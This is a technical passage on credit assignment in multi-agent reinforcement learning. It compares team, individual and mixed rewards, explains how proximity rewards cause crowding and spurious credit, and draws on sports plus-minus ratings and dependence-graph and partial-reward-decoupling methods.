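Their argument starts with work that is rewarded only indirectly. For example, visiting a switch room might earn an agent nothing but allow another agent, in a reward room, to collect a reward of *r*. An agent on its own gets nothing when it visits the switch and has to discover the connection later. In a team of *n*, it receives at least *r*/*n* if a teammate is collecting at that moment, so the useful action is rewarded immediately. If each teammate spends half its time in the reward room, the chance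 that at least one is there is 50% with one teammate and 94% with four. Radke and colleagues prove that in some environments this chance keeps rising with team size.

A second theorem shows an opposing effect, in which the average of many agents' rewards varies less as the team grows. Radke and colleagues conclude that the information this average carries about the agents' behaviour shrinks towards zero. The shrinking variance is weaker evidence for this than it looks, since a designer could multiply the reward by *n* and restore the variance without adding information. The underlying problem is low learnability, as with the 400 agents earlier.

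In experiments, the best team size was small. In a four-room version of the switch task, a lone agent got 25.2% of the best possible reward and a pair got 66.5%, which is close to the limit given how often the setup made agents move at random. Larger teams improved less and less on that, and their agents ended up valuing all their actions about equally. Some of the improvement from one agent to two comes from the task being easier for a pair, because two agents can split up while a lone agent has to travel back and forth.

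In Cleanup, a harder test, agents earn 1 point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, which earns nothing. Teams of two and four did best, with half the agents cleaning and half picking. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, and two of them worked the same stretch of river. But the score is an average per agent, and one orchard can grow only so many apples, so a larger team could score lower while picking more in total.

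### Mixing individual and team reward

A comparison with a fixed number of agents avoids that problem. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, put six agents in Cleanup, grouped them into three pairs and varied only how they shared their rewards. A credo is a set of three weights, adding up to 1, on the agent's own reward, the average reward of its pair and the average reward of all six agents. The table shows how much reward an agent receives under four credos when it, its partner or an agent from another pair picks an apple. The roles come from a typical run, and the scores are averages over the last quarter of training.

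| Credo | Own apple | Partner's apple | Other pair's apple | Roles the agents learned | Reward per agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six 100% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 4 clean, 2 pick | 230.3 |
| Self 20%, all six 80% | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 2 clean, 4 pick | 305.5 |
| Self 40%, pair 60% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | Fewer than 2 full-time cleaners | 249.8 |
| Self 20%, pair 80% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 2 clean, 4 pick | 299.4 |

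The mix with 20% of the weight on an agent's own reward and 80% on the reward of all six earned 33% more than full sharing. Full sharing did worse because too many agents did the cleaning, which earns no direct reward, and not because agents shirked. Four agents cleaned while two picked apples, and the cleaners received enough shared reward that none of them learned to pick. A small weight on each agent's own apples was enough to get two of the four to start picking.

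When agents put 40% of the weight on their own reward, the failure looked more like ordinary free-riding. Only one pair reliably supplied a cleaner, and an agent from another pair tried to pick apples while relying on that cleaner. Agents with purely individual rewards did worst. The most productive mixes therefore lie between pure self-interest and full sharing, at least in this game.

Packet routing gives some support from a different kind of task. Mao and colleagues trained routers to split traffic so that no link in a network became overloaded. The team reward depended on the busiest link in the whole network, while a local reward depended on the busiest link near a router or on its routes. With the team reward alone, training converged in 10% to 30% of runs, depending on the network. Adding a local reward raised this to 30% to 90%. The best results came from gradually reducing the local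 reward's weight during training, so that the agents finished with the team's goal. Each figure is based on only ten runs. Mao and colleagues also did not measure whether any router had been idle, so the whole gain may come from clearer feedback rather than less free-riding.

The right mix varies from task to task, so Tilbury and Radke (2025), in *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, let the agents learn it. Each agent has a second policy that adjusts its reward-sharing weights every 96 episodes. In Cleanup, six agents that started with full sharing and learned to adjust it earned 34.2% more than agents that kept full sharing. Agents with fixed sharing within pairs earned slightly more than the agents that adjusted their sharing. New agents trained from scratch with the learned weights earned the most of any group, by a small margin, and their rewards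 were distributed more equally than those of the fixed pairs.

Their sharing rule keeps the budget balanced. Each agent commits a fraction of its reward to a common pool and draws from the pool in proportion to that fraction. Suppose a picker earns 10 and commits half, while a cleaner earns nothing and commits everything. The pool holds 5, of which the cleaner gets 3.33 and the picker 1.67. This supports the cleaner well, since it gives up nothing by committing fully. But an agent that sat idle by the river could also commit fully and would receive the same amount as the cleaner.

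### A team bonus in a bakery chain

Team rewards for human workers have had less bleak results than a quick reading of Holmstrom might suggest. For *Team Incentives and Performance*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017) ran a field experiment with a German bakery chain that had 193 shops and 1,300 employees, giving a team bonus to randomly chosen shops. The bonus rewarded shops for beating a sales target, according to the working-paper version by Friebel, Zubanov and colleagues, *Team incentives and performance*. Rewarding individual performance would have been difficult because the firm did not measure it and staff moved between tasks as needed.

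Sales and customer visits both rose by about 3%. Each dollar spent on the bonus brought in $3.80 in sales and $2.10 in profit. Output rose even though, with nearly seven employees per shop, each worker's own effort could have only a small effect on whether the shop hit its target.

This is compatible with the theorem, which compares a shared reward with the best possible plan, whereas the experiment compared a shared bonus with no bonus. The chain also kept part of the extra profit and paid out only above a target, so its scheme was closer to Holmstrom's remedy than to a partnership.

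Friebel and colleagues' analysis suggests that complementary efforts overcame free-riding, and they found little sign that peer pressure had done so. Efforts are complementary when one person's work makes a colleague's work more productive, as when a quick baker gives the person at the counter more to sell. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024) describes how such links spread an incentive through a team. If one member starts to work harder, those whose efforts complement that member's have more reason to work hard, and those whose efforts could replace that member's have less. At site B the agents are substitutes, so once one arrives, the others have no reason to come.

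## Crowding around the same success

Crowding means that too many agents gather at one source of reward while other sources go unattended. In the earlier example, site B could stay empty because the trip burned the traveller's own fuel. Under a proximity reward, B can stay empty even if travel is free and every agent works hard and makes no mistakes, because each agent goes where its own reward is highest.

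Suppose every agent at a site receives the site's full value, which is 12 at A and 3 at B. An agent at B can raise its reward from 3 to 12 by moving to A, whatever the other two do. All three end up at A and collect 36 points between them, but the team produces only 12 of a possible 15.

Dividing the 12 among the agents at A shrinks each share as more agents arrive, but this budget balance doesn't prevent crowding. Three agents at A still get 4 each, and one that left for B would get 3, so all three stay and the team again produces 12. An agent that left A would give up its share of 4, but the team would lose nothing at A, because the other two would still collect the full 12.

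Equal division spreads the agents out only if the neglected site is valuable enough or the popular one is crowded enough. With three agents, B would have to be worth more than 4. With five agents, B's current value of 3 is enough. Four agents at A get 3 each, and the fifth gets 3 at B but would get only 2.4 by moving to A. The team then produces 15, though two agents could do the same work.

Equal division still does much better than full payment when there are many good sites. With ten agents, one site worth 12 points and nine worth 11 each, all ten agents go to the best site under full payment, leaving 99 points uncollected. Under equal division, one agent goes to each site. In games of this kind, equal division always achieves at least half of the best possible result.

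*Cooperative Patrol Routing* (2025) describes a similar sequence in a simulation of police patrols. The designers wanted the patrols to cover as much of an area as possible, with more weight on important places. They first rewarded each patrol with the value of the place it visited, and all the patrols moved to one valuable place and stayed there. They then divided the value by the number of visits, so that a place became less rewarding each time a patrol returned. All the patrols then moved to a group of neighbouring valuable places and stayed there, rather than spreading across the map.

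### Thirty rovers

The rover simulations that Agogino and Tumer published in 2005 compare a proximity reward with several alternatives on the same task. Thirty rovers start near the middle of a map of 100 by 115 units and have 15 steps to observe points of interest. An observation is worth the site's value divided by the squared distance to it, and any distance under 5 units counts as 5. For the team, only the closest observation of each site counts:

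$$G = \sum_j \frac{V_j}{\min_i \delta_{ij}}$$

Here $V_j$ is the value of site $j$ and $\delta_{ij}$ is the squared distance from rover $i$ to that site. A site worth 10 gives the team 10/25, or 0.4, when one rover is within 5 units of it. If twenty rovers are that close, the team still gets 0.4.

Each rover has eight sensor readings, which measure how many sites and how many other rovers are nearby in each of four directions. A small neural network turns the readings into a move, and the simulation adds 10% noise to it. Agogino and Tumer trained the rovers with four different rewards:

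- The closeness reward adds up the value of the rover's own observations of all the sites, as if it were the only rover on the map.
- The team reward gives every rover the full *G*.
- The difference reward is *G* minus what *G* would have been without that rover. If a teammate has observed a site equally well, the rover gets nothing for it.
- The limited difference reward makes the same calculation but takes account only of teammates within 10 units.

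The experiments used two worlds. In the fixed world, fifteen sites worth 3 each lay to the left and a single site worth 10 lay to the right, in the same positions every time. In the changing world, each episode scattered 100 equally valuable sites at random in a square around the starting point, so the rovers had to learn a general way of searching.

| Reward | Fixed world | Changing world |
| --- | --- | --- |
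| Closeness | Fast learning, then mediocre results | Worst, and results fell during training |
| Team, in full | Slow learning, but overtook closeness | Poor |
| Difference | Very good | Best |
| Limited difference | Best | Good |

The most striking result is that the team's performance fell in the changing world even though the closeness reward has perfect learnability. The rovers used its clear signal to learn behaviour that hurt the team. Agogino and Tumer conclude that learning from such a reward can be worse than acting at random.

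### Where the closeness reward turned against the team

To find the cause, Agogino and Tumer let the rovers move at random, recorded the situations they encountered and measured each reward's alignment in each kind of situation. In the fixed world, the closeness reward was well aligned where there were many sites and few other rovers. A rover alone among unobserved sites helps the team by getting closer to them.

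In the changing world, the closeness reward was consistently aligned only where a rover was far from both the sites and its teammates, which is where its choices matter least. Closer to the sites, it was often anti-aligned, meaning its alignment was worse than chance. This can happen when a rover leaves a site that only it was observing and joins others in a richer area. Its own reward rises while the team's result falls, as when the agent at B moves to A. Rovers that have all learned to head for the richest area probably end up observing the same sites, whereas rovers that move at random scatter somewhat.

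In the fixed world, the closeness reward was also anti-aligned in a strip between the sites on the left and the valuable site on the right. Suppose the fifteen sites on the left sit together, with a combined value of 45. A rover 20 units from them and 60 units from the site on the right has a closeness reward of about 0.115. If it moves 10 units to the right, its reward drops to 0.054. But if other rovers are already closer to the left-hand sites and this one is the closest to the right-hand site, the same move starts a trip that the team needs and raises the team's result by about 0.001.

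The limited difference reward largely removed this barrier. Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer (2014), in *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration*, describe two "aligned bridges" across the strip, where a rover's reward and the team's result rise together. Elsewhere in the strip, crossing doesn't raise the rover's reward, but it no longer lowers it.

A circle with a radius of 10 units covers about 3% of the map, so the limited version needs only about 3% of the information on where the other rovers are. It even beat the full difference reward in the fixed world. Ignoring distant teammates reduced alignment somewhat, but this was outweighed by making the reward easier to learn from near the sites. However, Yliniemi and colleagues point out that two rovers on opposite sides of a site can both observe it while out of range of each other, and each then receives full credit.

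The experiment measured the team's total, not how many rovers gathered at each site, so the evidence for crowding comes from the alignment measurements. Some of the loss in the fixed world came from the strip between the sites, which would hinder even a single rover. But before any training took place, the alignment measurements predicted which rewards would fail. Agogino and Tumer (2008) report in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, a later version of the study, that finding a good reward this way was about a hundred times faster than running full simulations.

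### Chasing the ball

In simulated football, designers often reward players for running towards the ball, because a player that never reaches it can't learn to kick, pass or score. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) gave this reward to every player in a two-a-side game where the players had simple bodies. Both teammates soon converged on the ball, and the share of time they spent at least 5 metres apart fell.

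The players later spread out again. Training used a population of 32 agents, in which agents that did poorly in matches copied the networks and reward settings of those that did better, with small random changes. Over time, the weight on approaching the ball shrank relative to the other rewards, and long passes became more common. This suggests that the approach reward helped beginners but hindered good players. The players were improving in other ways at the same time, so the lower weight may not be the only reason they spread out.

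A more direct remedy is to reward a player for approaching the ball only while it is closer to the ball than its teammate. The same group did this two years later in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021), with humanoid players that had to learn to run and to get up after a fall. Both teammates still crowded around the ball during roughly the first 24 hours of training.

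The researchers tracked this with a measure called division of labour. It is the share of the time with at least one teammate within 2 metres of the ball that the other teammate spends farther away. The measure fell at first, then rose above 0.85 by the end of six weeks of training. The early crowding has at least two plausible causes. A player can still gain by overtaking its teammate to become the closest, so the rule encourages them to race for the ball. The teammates were also two copies of the same policy, so they would tend to make the same move in similar positions.

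Rewarding players for spreading out did not improve on this. The researchers added one reward for kicking the ball towards a teammate and another for controlling more of the pitch. These teams played well, but worse than teams without the extra rewards, and they moved the ball towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly. Removing the approach reward didn't solve the problem either. Players trained only on goals scored and conceded were slow and couldn't get up after a fall, although they also lacked the reward for moving the ball towards the goal.

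A bonus for spreading out can fail to prevent crowding. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies*, Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora (2025) trained teams of three with a small reward for moving towards the ball and a bonus for players' average distance from their teammates. They compared three learning algorithms under the same rewards. With one, the whole team chased the ball, though those teams had also had less training than the others. With PPO, a widely used algorithm, one player usually stayed back as a goalkeeper while the other two bunched together in attack.

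The PPO teams nevertheless had a large average distance between players because the goalkeeper was far from the others. If two attackers stand side by side and the goalkeeper is 30 units behind them, each attacker is on average 15 units from its teammates. Both can collect the bonus while getting in each other's way. The third algorithm kept the players in a more stable formation. It lets players exchange information before they choose their actions, and it discourages them from processing the situation in the same way. Since the rewards were the same, the difference must come from the algorithms or the amount of training.

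*MARLadona* (2024) gives players the approach reward only when no one on their team has the ball, so once one player has it, the others gain nothing by running towards it. The rule still rewards the whole team for chasing a loose ball. The trained team won about 67% of its games against HELIOS, an established robot-football program, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

Ball-chasing can also occur without a proximity reward. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) gave all the players a team reward for goals and for moving the ball forward. When the players had to share one identical policy, they most often all chased the ball. In one five-a-side version, these teams averaged a score of 0.75, where 1 means scoring in every match, while teams whose players could differ by a controlled amount averaged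 about 1.

As with the costly trip to B, three agents that share one policy and the same observations have no way to decide who goes. Even with free travel and the full team reward, their best policy is for each to go to B with probability one third. The team then averages about 13.7 points, compared with 15 for agents that can take different roles. A designer who sees agents crowding should check whether they can behave differently before blaming the reward.

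### Making duplicate work worth less

Several recent designs reduce an agent's reward when others have already covered the same ground. *COLMAR* (2026) trains a team of agents to build a 3D model of their surroundings. Each agent earns a reward for the new surface it records, and the reward shrinks as more agents look at the same region. The design also penalises crowding based on an agent's distance to its nearest neighbour, so a faraway teammate can't hide a close one, whereas the goalkeeper did in the football game.

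Shrinking the reward as overlap grows has the same limit as dividing the 12 points at site A, because a reduced share of a rich region can still be worth more than all of a poor one. A stronger correction ties the reward to what each agent adds. *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare* (2026) does this for several policies that explore an orchard in parallel. The method calculates how much of the combined coverage would be lost without each policy and shifts an exploration bonus towards the policies that add the most. The total bonus stays the same, so a policy that repeats another's rows loses some of its bonus to one that covers new rows.

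There is some direct evidence that this works better than a team reward. In a coverage task, *Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation* (2026) compared a reward for each agent's own addition to the team's coverage with a shared reward for the team's step-to-step progress. The agents learned to coordinate better with the individual reward. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the team-reward method is the researchers' own extension of a single-agent algorithm.

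If the designer knows where the agents need to go, the program can assign each agent a different target and reward closeness only to that target. Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024) trained agents this way in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using assignments that sent one agent to each goal and kept the longest trip as short as possible. The trained agents covered almost all the goals using only what they could observe nearby, and they travelled more efficiently than agents trained with random assignments. Assigning separate targets keeps the frequent feedback of a proximity reward while removing the incentive to gather. The method would not help the patrols or rovers if nobody knew in advance which places were worth visiting.

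### When a crowd is worth having

Agents gathering in one place are not always making a mistake. Agogino and Tumer note that a 3D image of an object may need pictures from two rovers, in which case a second observation has value of its own. Whether an agent should join a site depends on how much it would add there compared with how much it would add elsewhere. If $v_A(k)$ is what the team gets from site A with $k$ agents, and $v_B(m)$ is what it gets from site B with $m$ agents, the next agent should go to A when

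$$v_A(k+1)-v_A(k) > v_B(m+1)-v_B(m)$$

In the original example, the first agent at A adds 12 and every later one adds nothing, so the condition fails as soon as one agent is there and B is empty. Many real tasks are less extreme but still have diminishing returns. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) studies team rewards that are submodular, meaning that an extra agent adds at least as much to a small team as to a larger one. When drones track objects, for example, each extra drone finds fewer objects that the others have missed. A proximity reward that gives every arriving agent the same amount therefore over-rewards the later ones.

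The opposite holds for tasks that need several agents at once, where the agents achieve nothing until the last one needed arrives. Even in these tasks, crowding doesn't always help. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) tested five rovers on a map with a single site that all five had to observe together. Rovers rewarded for their own exploration clustered in the same regions and failed to observe the site.

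Extra agents at a site can also protect the team against individual failures. Suppose each agent in the example fails independently with some probability, and a site yields its value if at least one agent there succeeds. The table compares the team's average result when all three agents go to A with its result when two go to A and one goes to B.

| Chance that an agent fails | All three at A | Two at A, one at B |
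| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| 20% | 11.9 | 13.9 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 70% | 7.9 | 7.0 |

Above a failure rate of 50%, the third agent is worth more as a backup at A than as the only agent at B. Under both full and divided proximity rewards, all three agents go to A at every failure rate in the table, so these rewards produce the best arrangement only when the failure rate is above 50%. Even at a failure rate of 70%, the third agent changes the outcome at A in only about 15% of trials, those in which the other two fail and it succeeds.

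## Agents who were present but did not contribute

A third agent at site A makes a difference only when the other two fail, but a proximity reward credits it for every success there. This is spurious co-location, in which an agent gets credit for a success because it was there, although the result would have been the same without it. The agent may even be working hard at something that has no effect on the result. Presence and success are correlated in the record, and the reward is assigned as if presence caused success.

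### A hundred episodes with two agents

Suppose agents *i* and *j* take part in 100 episodes, usually together but sometimes alone.

| Agents present | Episodes | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *i* and *j* | 90 | 72 | 0.80 |
| *j* alone | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| *i* alone | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Presence credit of 1 point per success gives agent *i* 72 points from 95 episodes, an average of 0.76. Agent *j* gets 76 points from its 95 episodes, an average of 0.80, so the two look almost equally useful.

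Comparing episodes with and without each agent gives a very different answer. The success rate is 0.80 whether or not *i* joins *j*, so *i* appears to contribute nothing. Without *j*, the rate falls to 0, so *j* appears to contribute 0.80.

This is a better answer, but it rests on only five episodes for each agent. If *j* had succeeded alone three times instead of four, the estimate for *i* would have been 0.20. If *j*'s true success rate alone were only 50%, *i* would be adding 0.30, but *j* would still succeed in at least four of five episodes about 19% of the time. The evidence that *j* matters is stronger, because if *i* could succeed alone half the time, it would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time.

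The 90 joint episodes show only what the two agents achieve together, not how much each contributes. If their contributions simply add up, the episodes imply a sum of about 0.80, which could be 0 and 0.80, 0.40 and 0.40, or 0.80 and 0. Another 90,000 joint episodes would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not show how to divide it between the agents.

Presence credit can make the record less informative as training proceeds. Agent *i* averages 0.80 points with *j* and nothing alone, so training rewards it for following *j*. Once it has learned to do so, the solo episodes that revealed its lack of contribution no longer occur.

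The designer therefore has to vary who takes part, or remove an agent and see how the results change. Leaving *i* out of 100 episodes instead of 5 would cut the typical chance error in its estimated contribution from about 0.18 to 0.06. The designer should choose these episodes at random. If *j* worked alone only on easy tasks, its solo success rate would be too high and would hide any help that *i* gives on hard ones. These trials are easy to run in a simulator, but a team doing real work loses output whenever the missing agent would have helped.

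### Plus-minus ratings in sport

Sports statisticians have long faced the same problem. A hockey player's plus-minus is the number of goals the player's team scores while the player is on the ice, minus the number it concedes in that time. Gramacy, Jensen and Taddy (2012) point out in *Estimating Player Contribution in Hockey with Regularized Logistic Regression* that this gives every player on the ice one unit of credit or blame for each goal. Players receive full credit or blame just for being present, so an average player who always skates with a star gets credit for the star's goals.

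Adjusted plus-minus tries to correct for the company a player keeps. Jacobs (2026), in *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era*, describes the basketball version, which divides each game into stints, the stretches of play between substitutions. For each stint, the model predicts the home team's points margin per 100 possessions from the players on court:

$$\text{margin} = \alpha + \sum_{\text{home players}} \beta_p \; - \sum_{\text{away players}} \beta_p$$

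Here $\beta_p$ is the rating of player $p$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Least squares, the standard fitting method, finds the ratings that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. A player who looks good only because of strong teammates should get a low rating, because the teammates' ratings already account for the margin.

This works only if the line-ups change enough. Coaches use stable rotations, so the same players often play together. In hockey, groups of two or three share almost all their time on the ice. Gramacy, Jensen and Taddy had data on 18,154 goals and 1,467 players, but only about 27,000 of more than a million possible pairs were on the ice together for a goal.

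*Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* (Josephs and Upton, 2024) uses an invented ten-minute game to show what can go wrong. A team of five has three players on court at a time, and player A is never on court without player B. B plays one minute without A, during which the team is outscored by 2 points.

| Player | Raw plus-minus | Least squares | Ridge | Ridge with pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
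| A | 5 | 2 | 1.64 | 0.254 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.253 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.101 |
| D | −1 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.005 |
| E | −3 | −2 | −1.78 | −0.108 |

Least squares gives A all the credit the pair earned, but this depends entirely on B's one minute without A. If the score in that minute had been level, least squares would have given 2 to B and 0 to A, with the other ratings unchanged. The nine remaining minutes fix the pair's total at 2, just as the 90 joint episodes fix the total for *i* and *j*.

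The usual fix is ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared ratings. Jacobs explains that the penalty reduces the effect of chance on the ratings, pulls them all towards zero and guarantees a single solution. It also favours even splits, because the squares of 2 and 0 add up to 4, while the squares of 1 and 1 add up to 2. If two players are always together, ridge regression gives them the same rating.

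*Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* (2017) defends equal ratings as intuitively correct for players who always play together, such as two central defenders. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but it doesn't show who earned it. If *i* and *j* had always worked together, ridge regression would have rated each at about 0.40, even if *i* had done nothing.

Macdonald (2012), in *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression*, reports that Pavel Datsyuk spent 90% of his time on the power play, when the opponents are short of players because of a penalty, alongside Nicklas Lidstrom. Least squares estimated Lidstrom's attacking contribution at near 4.0 goals per 60 minutes and Datsyuk's at below zero, although Datsyuk was one of the best forwards in the league. Ridge regression changed these estimates to 1.37 and 0.77. Macdonald also found that ridge ratings generally varied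 less from season to season, which is good evidence that they contain less noise, but a wrong split of credit between two regular partners could be just as stable.

Gramacy, Jensen and Taddy used a different penalty, the lasso, which sets a player's rating to exactly zero unless the evidence for an effect is strong. Most players then did not stand out as either good or bad. In a follow-up, *Hockey Player Performance via Regularized Logistic Regression* (2015), Gramacy, Taddy and Tian report that their adjusted rating matches salaries better than raw plus-minus does. But salary is a doubtful benchmark, since Gramacy, Jensen and Taddy had argued that some of the highest-paid players were not worth their cost.

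Predicting later games is a fairer test. *Dummy RAPM* (Watts, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) fitted ridge ratings to the games up to February in each of 16 NBA seasons, then used them to predict the margins of the March and April games from the line-ups that played. The best version explained about 18% of the variation in margins. The ratings clearly contain information, but they leave most of the variation unexplained, even with tens of thousands of stints per season.

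The same study shows how an incomplete record moves credit to the wrong player. Some analysts drop players with few minutes from the model, which may then attribute their effect to the regulars who were on court with them. Watts and colleagues added a count of the dropped players on each side, which improved the predictions in 13 of the 16 seasons, though by only 0.3% on average. They call the fitted values for these counts associations rather than causal effects, because injuries and the state of the game influence when such players come on. A coach who is trying to win won't bench a star at random for the sake of the data, but the designer of a training run can remove agents at random.

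### Whether an agent could have affected the reward in time

Knowing whether an agent's actions could have affected a reward is more useful than knowing how close the agent was, since distance is only a rough guide to influence. An agent may be beside a success it had no way to influence, or may have set one up from across the map ten steps earlier.

Le and Ta build this question into the learning algorithm. They draw a dependence graph, with a link from one agent to another whenever the first agent's state or action can affect the second's state at the next step. The links can change as the agents move. Influence travels one link per step, and the meeting time is the number of steps it takes to get from one agent to another.

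Suppose a loader hands boxes to a packer, who hands parcels to a driver. The loader's current action can change the packer's situation one step later and the driver's two steps later, so the meeting time from loader to driver is 2. The driver's rewards now and at the next step cannot depend on that action, and Le and Ta leave them out when updating the loader's policy.

Their method is a policy gradient, which makes an action more likely if high rewards tend to follow it. The part of agent *j*'s update that comes from agent *i*'s rewards is proportional to

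$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_j(a^j \mid s^j) \sum_{k \ge T_{ji}} \gamma^k r^i_k\right]$$

The first factor is the direction in which to change *j*'s policy to make its action $a^j$ in state $s^j$ more likely. The sum contains *i*'s discounted rewards, starting at the meeting time $T_{ji}$ rather than at the moment of the action. If *j* can never influence *i*, the meeting time is infinite and the sum is zero. An agent's meeting time with itself is zero, so it keeps all its own rewards.

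If the graph is correct, dropping the early rewards does not change the average update. A reward that an action cannot affect is as likely to follow a good action as a bad one, so it adds noise to individual updates but cancels out over many episodes. Every agent still learns to increase the sum of all the agents' rewards. Agent *i* in the earlier example would have no incentive to follow *j*, because following *j* adds nothing to that sum.

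Under the 1864 prize law, a ship could qualify if it had been able to give effective aid, even if it gave none. The graph applies much the same test to agents. If *i* and *j* work in the same room and could bump into each other, the graph links them and keeps *j*'s rewards in *i*'s updates, even if *i* contributed nothing to those rewards. The algorithm must still learn from repeated trials that *i*'s actions make no difference to them.

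Le and Ta also prove how much data the method can save. For each ordered pair of *N* agents, including each agent with itself, they raise the discount factor to the power of the meeting time, which gives 1 for an immediate influence and 0 for none, and take the largest expected value over all situations and policies. These values add up to a total Γ between *N* and *N*². Their bound on the number of samples is Γ/*N*² times the bound for the ordinary policy gradient.

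If no agent affects any other, the bound grows with *N*² instead of *N*³, a twentyfold reduction for 20 agents. If every agent affects every other immediately, both bounds grow with *N*⁴, so there is no reduction. Short delays help very little. With a discount factor of 0.99, a meeting time of 10 steps still counts as 0.90, and 100 steps counts as 0.37. The bounds also cover only how fast learning reaches policies that small changes can't improve, and these may not be the best possible policies.

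The largest gains came in the six foraging scenarios from the earlier comparison. Independent learners had almost the same average score there with individual rewards as with the team reward, but the two rewards did poorly in different scenarios. Individual rewards beat the team reward in the three scenarios where the game rewarded each agent that helped to collect an item. In the other three, at least two agents had to collect an item together, but only the one with the highest level was rewarded. Learners with individual rewards failed completely in two of these. The dependence-graph method did well in all six.

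It did not do better everywhere. In SMAClite, a combat game, it mostly matched the team reward, and QMIX was consistently strong.

For the foraging game, Le and Ta also built a graph by hand, linking each agent to at most two others within two grid steps, and it did about as well as the graph their method learned. This result favours using distance. Foragers have to stand next to food to collect it, so in this game the agents that can affect each other are usually close together. But distance here only selects which rewards enter an agent's update. Agents are not rewarded for being close, so the graph gives them no reason to gather.

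Learning the graph from data brings back the co-location problem. Le and Ta train one network to predict an agent's action from its own state, and another that also receives a teammate's state before and after the action. If the extra information cuts the uncertainty by more than 10%, they conclude that the action affected the teammate and draw a link. However, an agent that merely watches a teammate walk past also has information about what that teammate did. Le and Ta acknowledge that this can create many redundant links. To reduce the problem, they first train a filter that keeps only the information relevant to an agent's own actions. They also shrink the rewards of unlinked teammates to about 5% instead of removing them, in case the graph is wrong.

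### Learning which teammates matter

Partial reward decoupling addresses the simpler question of whether an agent's current action affects a teammate's future rewards at all. In *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling*, Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021) define the agent's relevant set as the teammates whose expected rewards the action affects. They prove that removing the rewards of teammates outside this set from the agent's update leaves the average update unchanged.

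Their example is a car factory in which one robot puts wheels on a conveyor belt, another adds car bodies, and a third assembles the cars. The first two can ignore each other's rewards, but both have to consider the assembler's. If the wheel robot breaks down and blocks its neighbour, the neighbour's rewards become relevant too, so the set of rewards each robot considers has to change from step to step.

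The algorithm has to estimate the relevant sets. Freed and colleagues train a critic to predict each agent's future rewards from what all the agents see and do. The critic uses attention, which gives each input a weight and combines the inputs in those proportions. If the critic puts almost no weight on agent *i* when predicting agent *j*'s rewards, the algorithm drops *j*'s rewards from *i*'s update. The cut-off for this weight starts at zero and rises to 0.01 over the first 15,000 episodes, which gives the critic time to learn sensible weights.

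One experiment paired 30 agents at random and rewarded each one only for its partner's progress towards a goal. An agent's partner could be anywhere on the map, so distance would have been a poor guide to which agent affected its reward. Agents trained on individual rewards learned almost nothing, because no agent could affect its own reward. Agents learned faster with partial reward decoupling than with a team reward and reached a better result. Late in training, the updates also had less than a tenth of the variance of those from the team reward.

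*Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kapoor, Freed and colleagues, 2024) combined the method with PPO and replaced the cut-off with a softer rule that multiplies each teammate's reward by its attention weight. Across seven tasks, only QMIX outperformed the soft version, and only in a game where agents hold doors open for each other.

The method saves little if almost every agent is relevant to every other, as Kapoor and colleagues note for busy traffic junctions. A proximity reward can create that situation by drawing agents so close together that they constantly obstruct each other.

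### Influence or association

An attention weight is high when an input helps the critic predict reward, even if the input doesn't cause the reward. The proof in Freed and colleagues' paper covers only an agent's action, but their weights also cover its observations, because including them made training more stable. If *i* tends to stand beside *j* shortly before a success, the critic may use *i*'s position to predict the reward, and *i* then gets a high weight whatever it does there.

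A low weight can also be misleading. If two agents always act together, the critic can predict as well from one as from both, so it may give little weight to the one that contributed. The weight also does not measure the size of an effect, because the network multiplies it by other learned numbers that may be large or small.

Kapoor and colleagues provide the best evidence that the weights can distinguish agents that affect another agent's reward from those that are merely nearby. They put three teams of eight agents in the same space, started them at random positions and penalised an agent only for collisions within its own team. Members of other teams could be just as close but had no effect on its reward. Averaged over 5,000 episodes, the weights were substantial within teams and close to zero between them. However, the task made this fairly easy because each agent's observations included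 its team number, so the critic could learn to ignore agents with a different number. Most real tasks provide no such label.

The harm from a mistaken weight depends on how the algorithm uses it. When the algorithm uses weights only to decide which teammates' rewards to drop, keeping an irrelevant teammate's reward adds noise that averages out, but dropping a relevant teammate's reward stops the agent from learning to help that teammate. A cautious designer can therefore set a low cut-off and accept some irrelevant rewards.

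Kapoor and colleagues also have a version for tasks with a single team reward, where the risk is greater. It divides the team's return among the agents in proportion to the average attention each one receives, which the paper calls a heuristic. An agent that attracts attention because it is always near a success then gets a larger share, much as it would under a proximity reward. This version learned better than ordinary PPO with a team reward, but a better team score doesn't show that the shares were right. A designer could check them by rerunning episodes with one agent's action changed and everything else held fixed, which is also the idea behind counterfactual baselines.

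## Agents who contributed without being present

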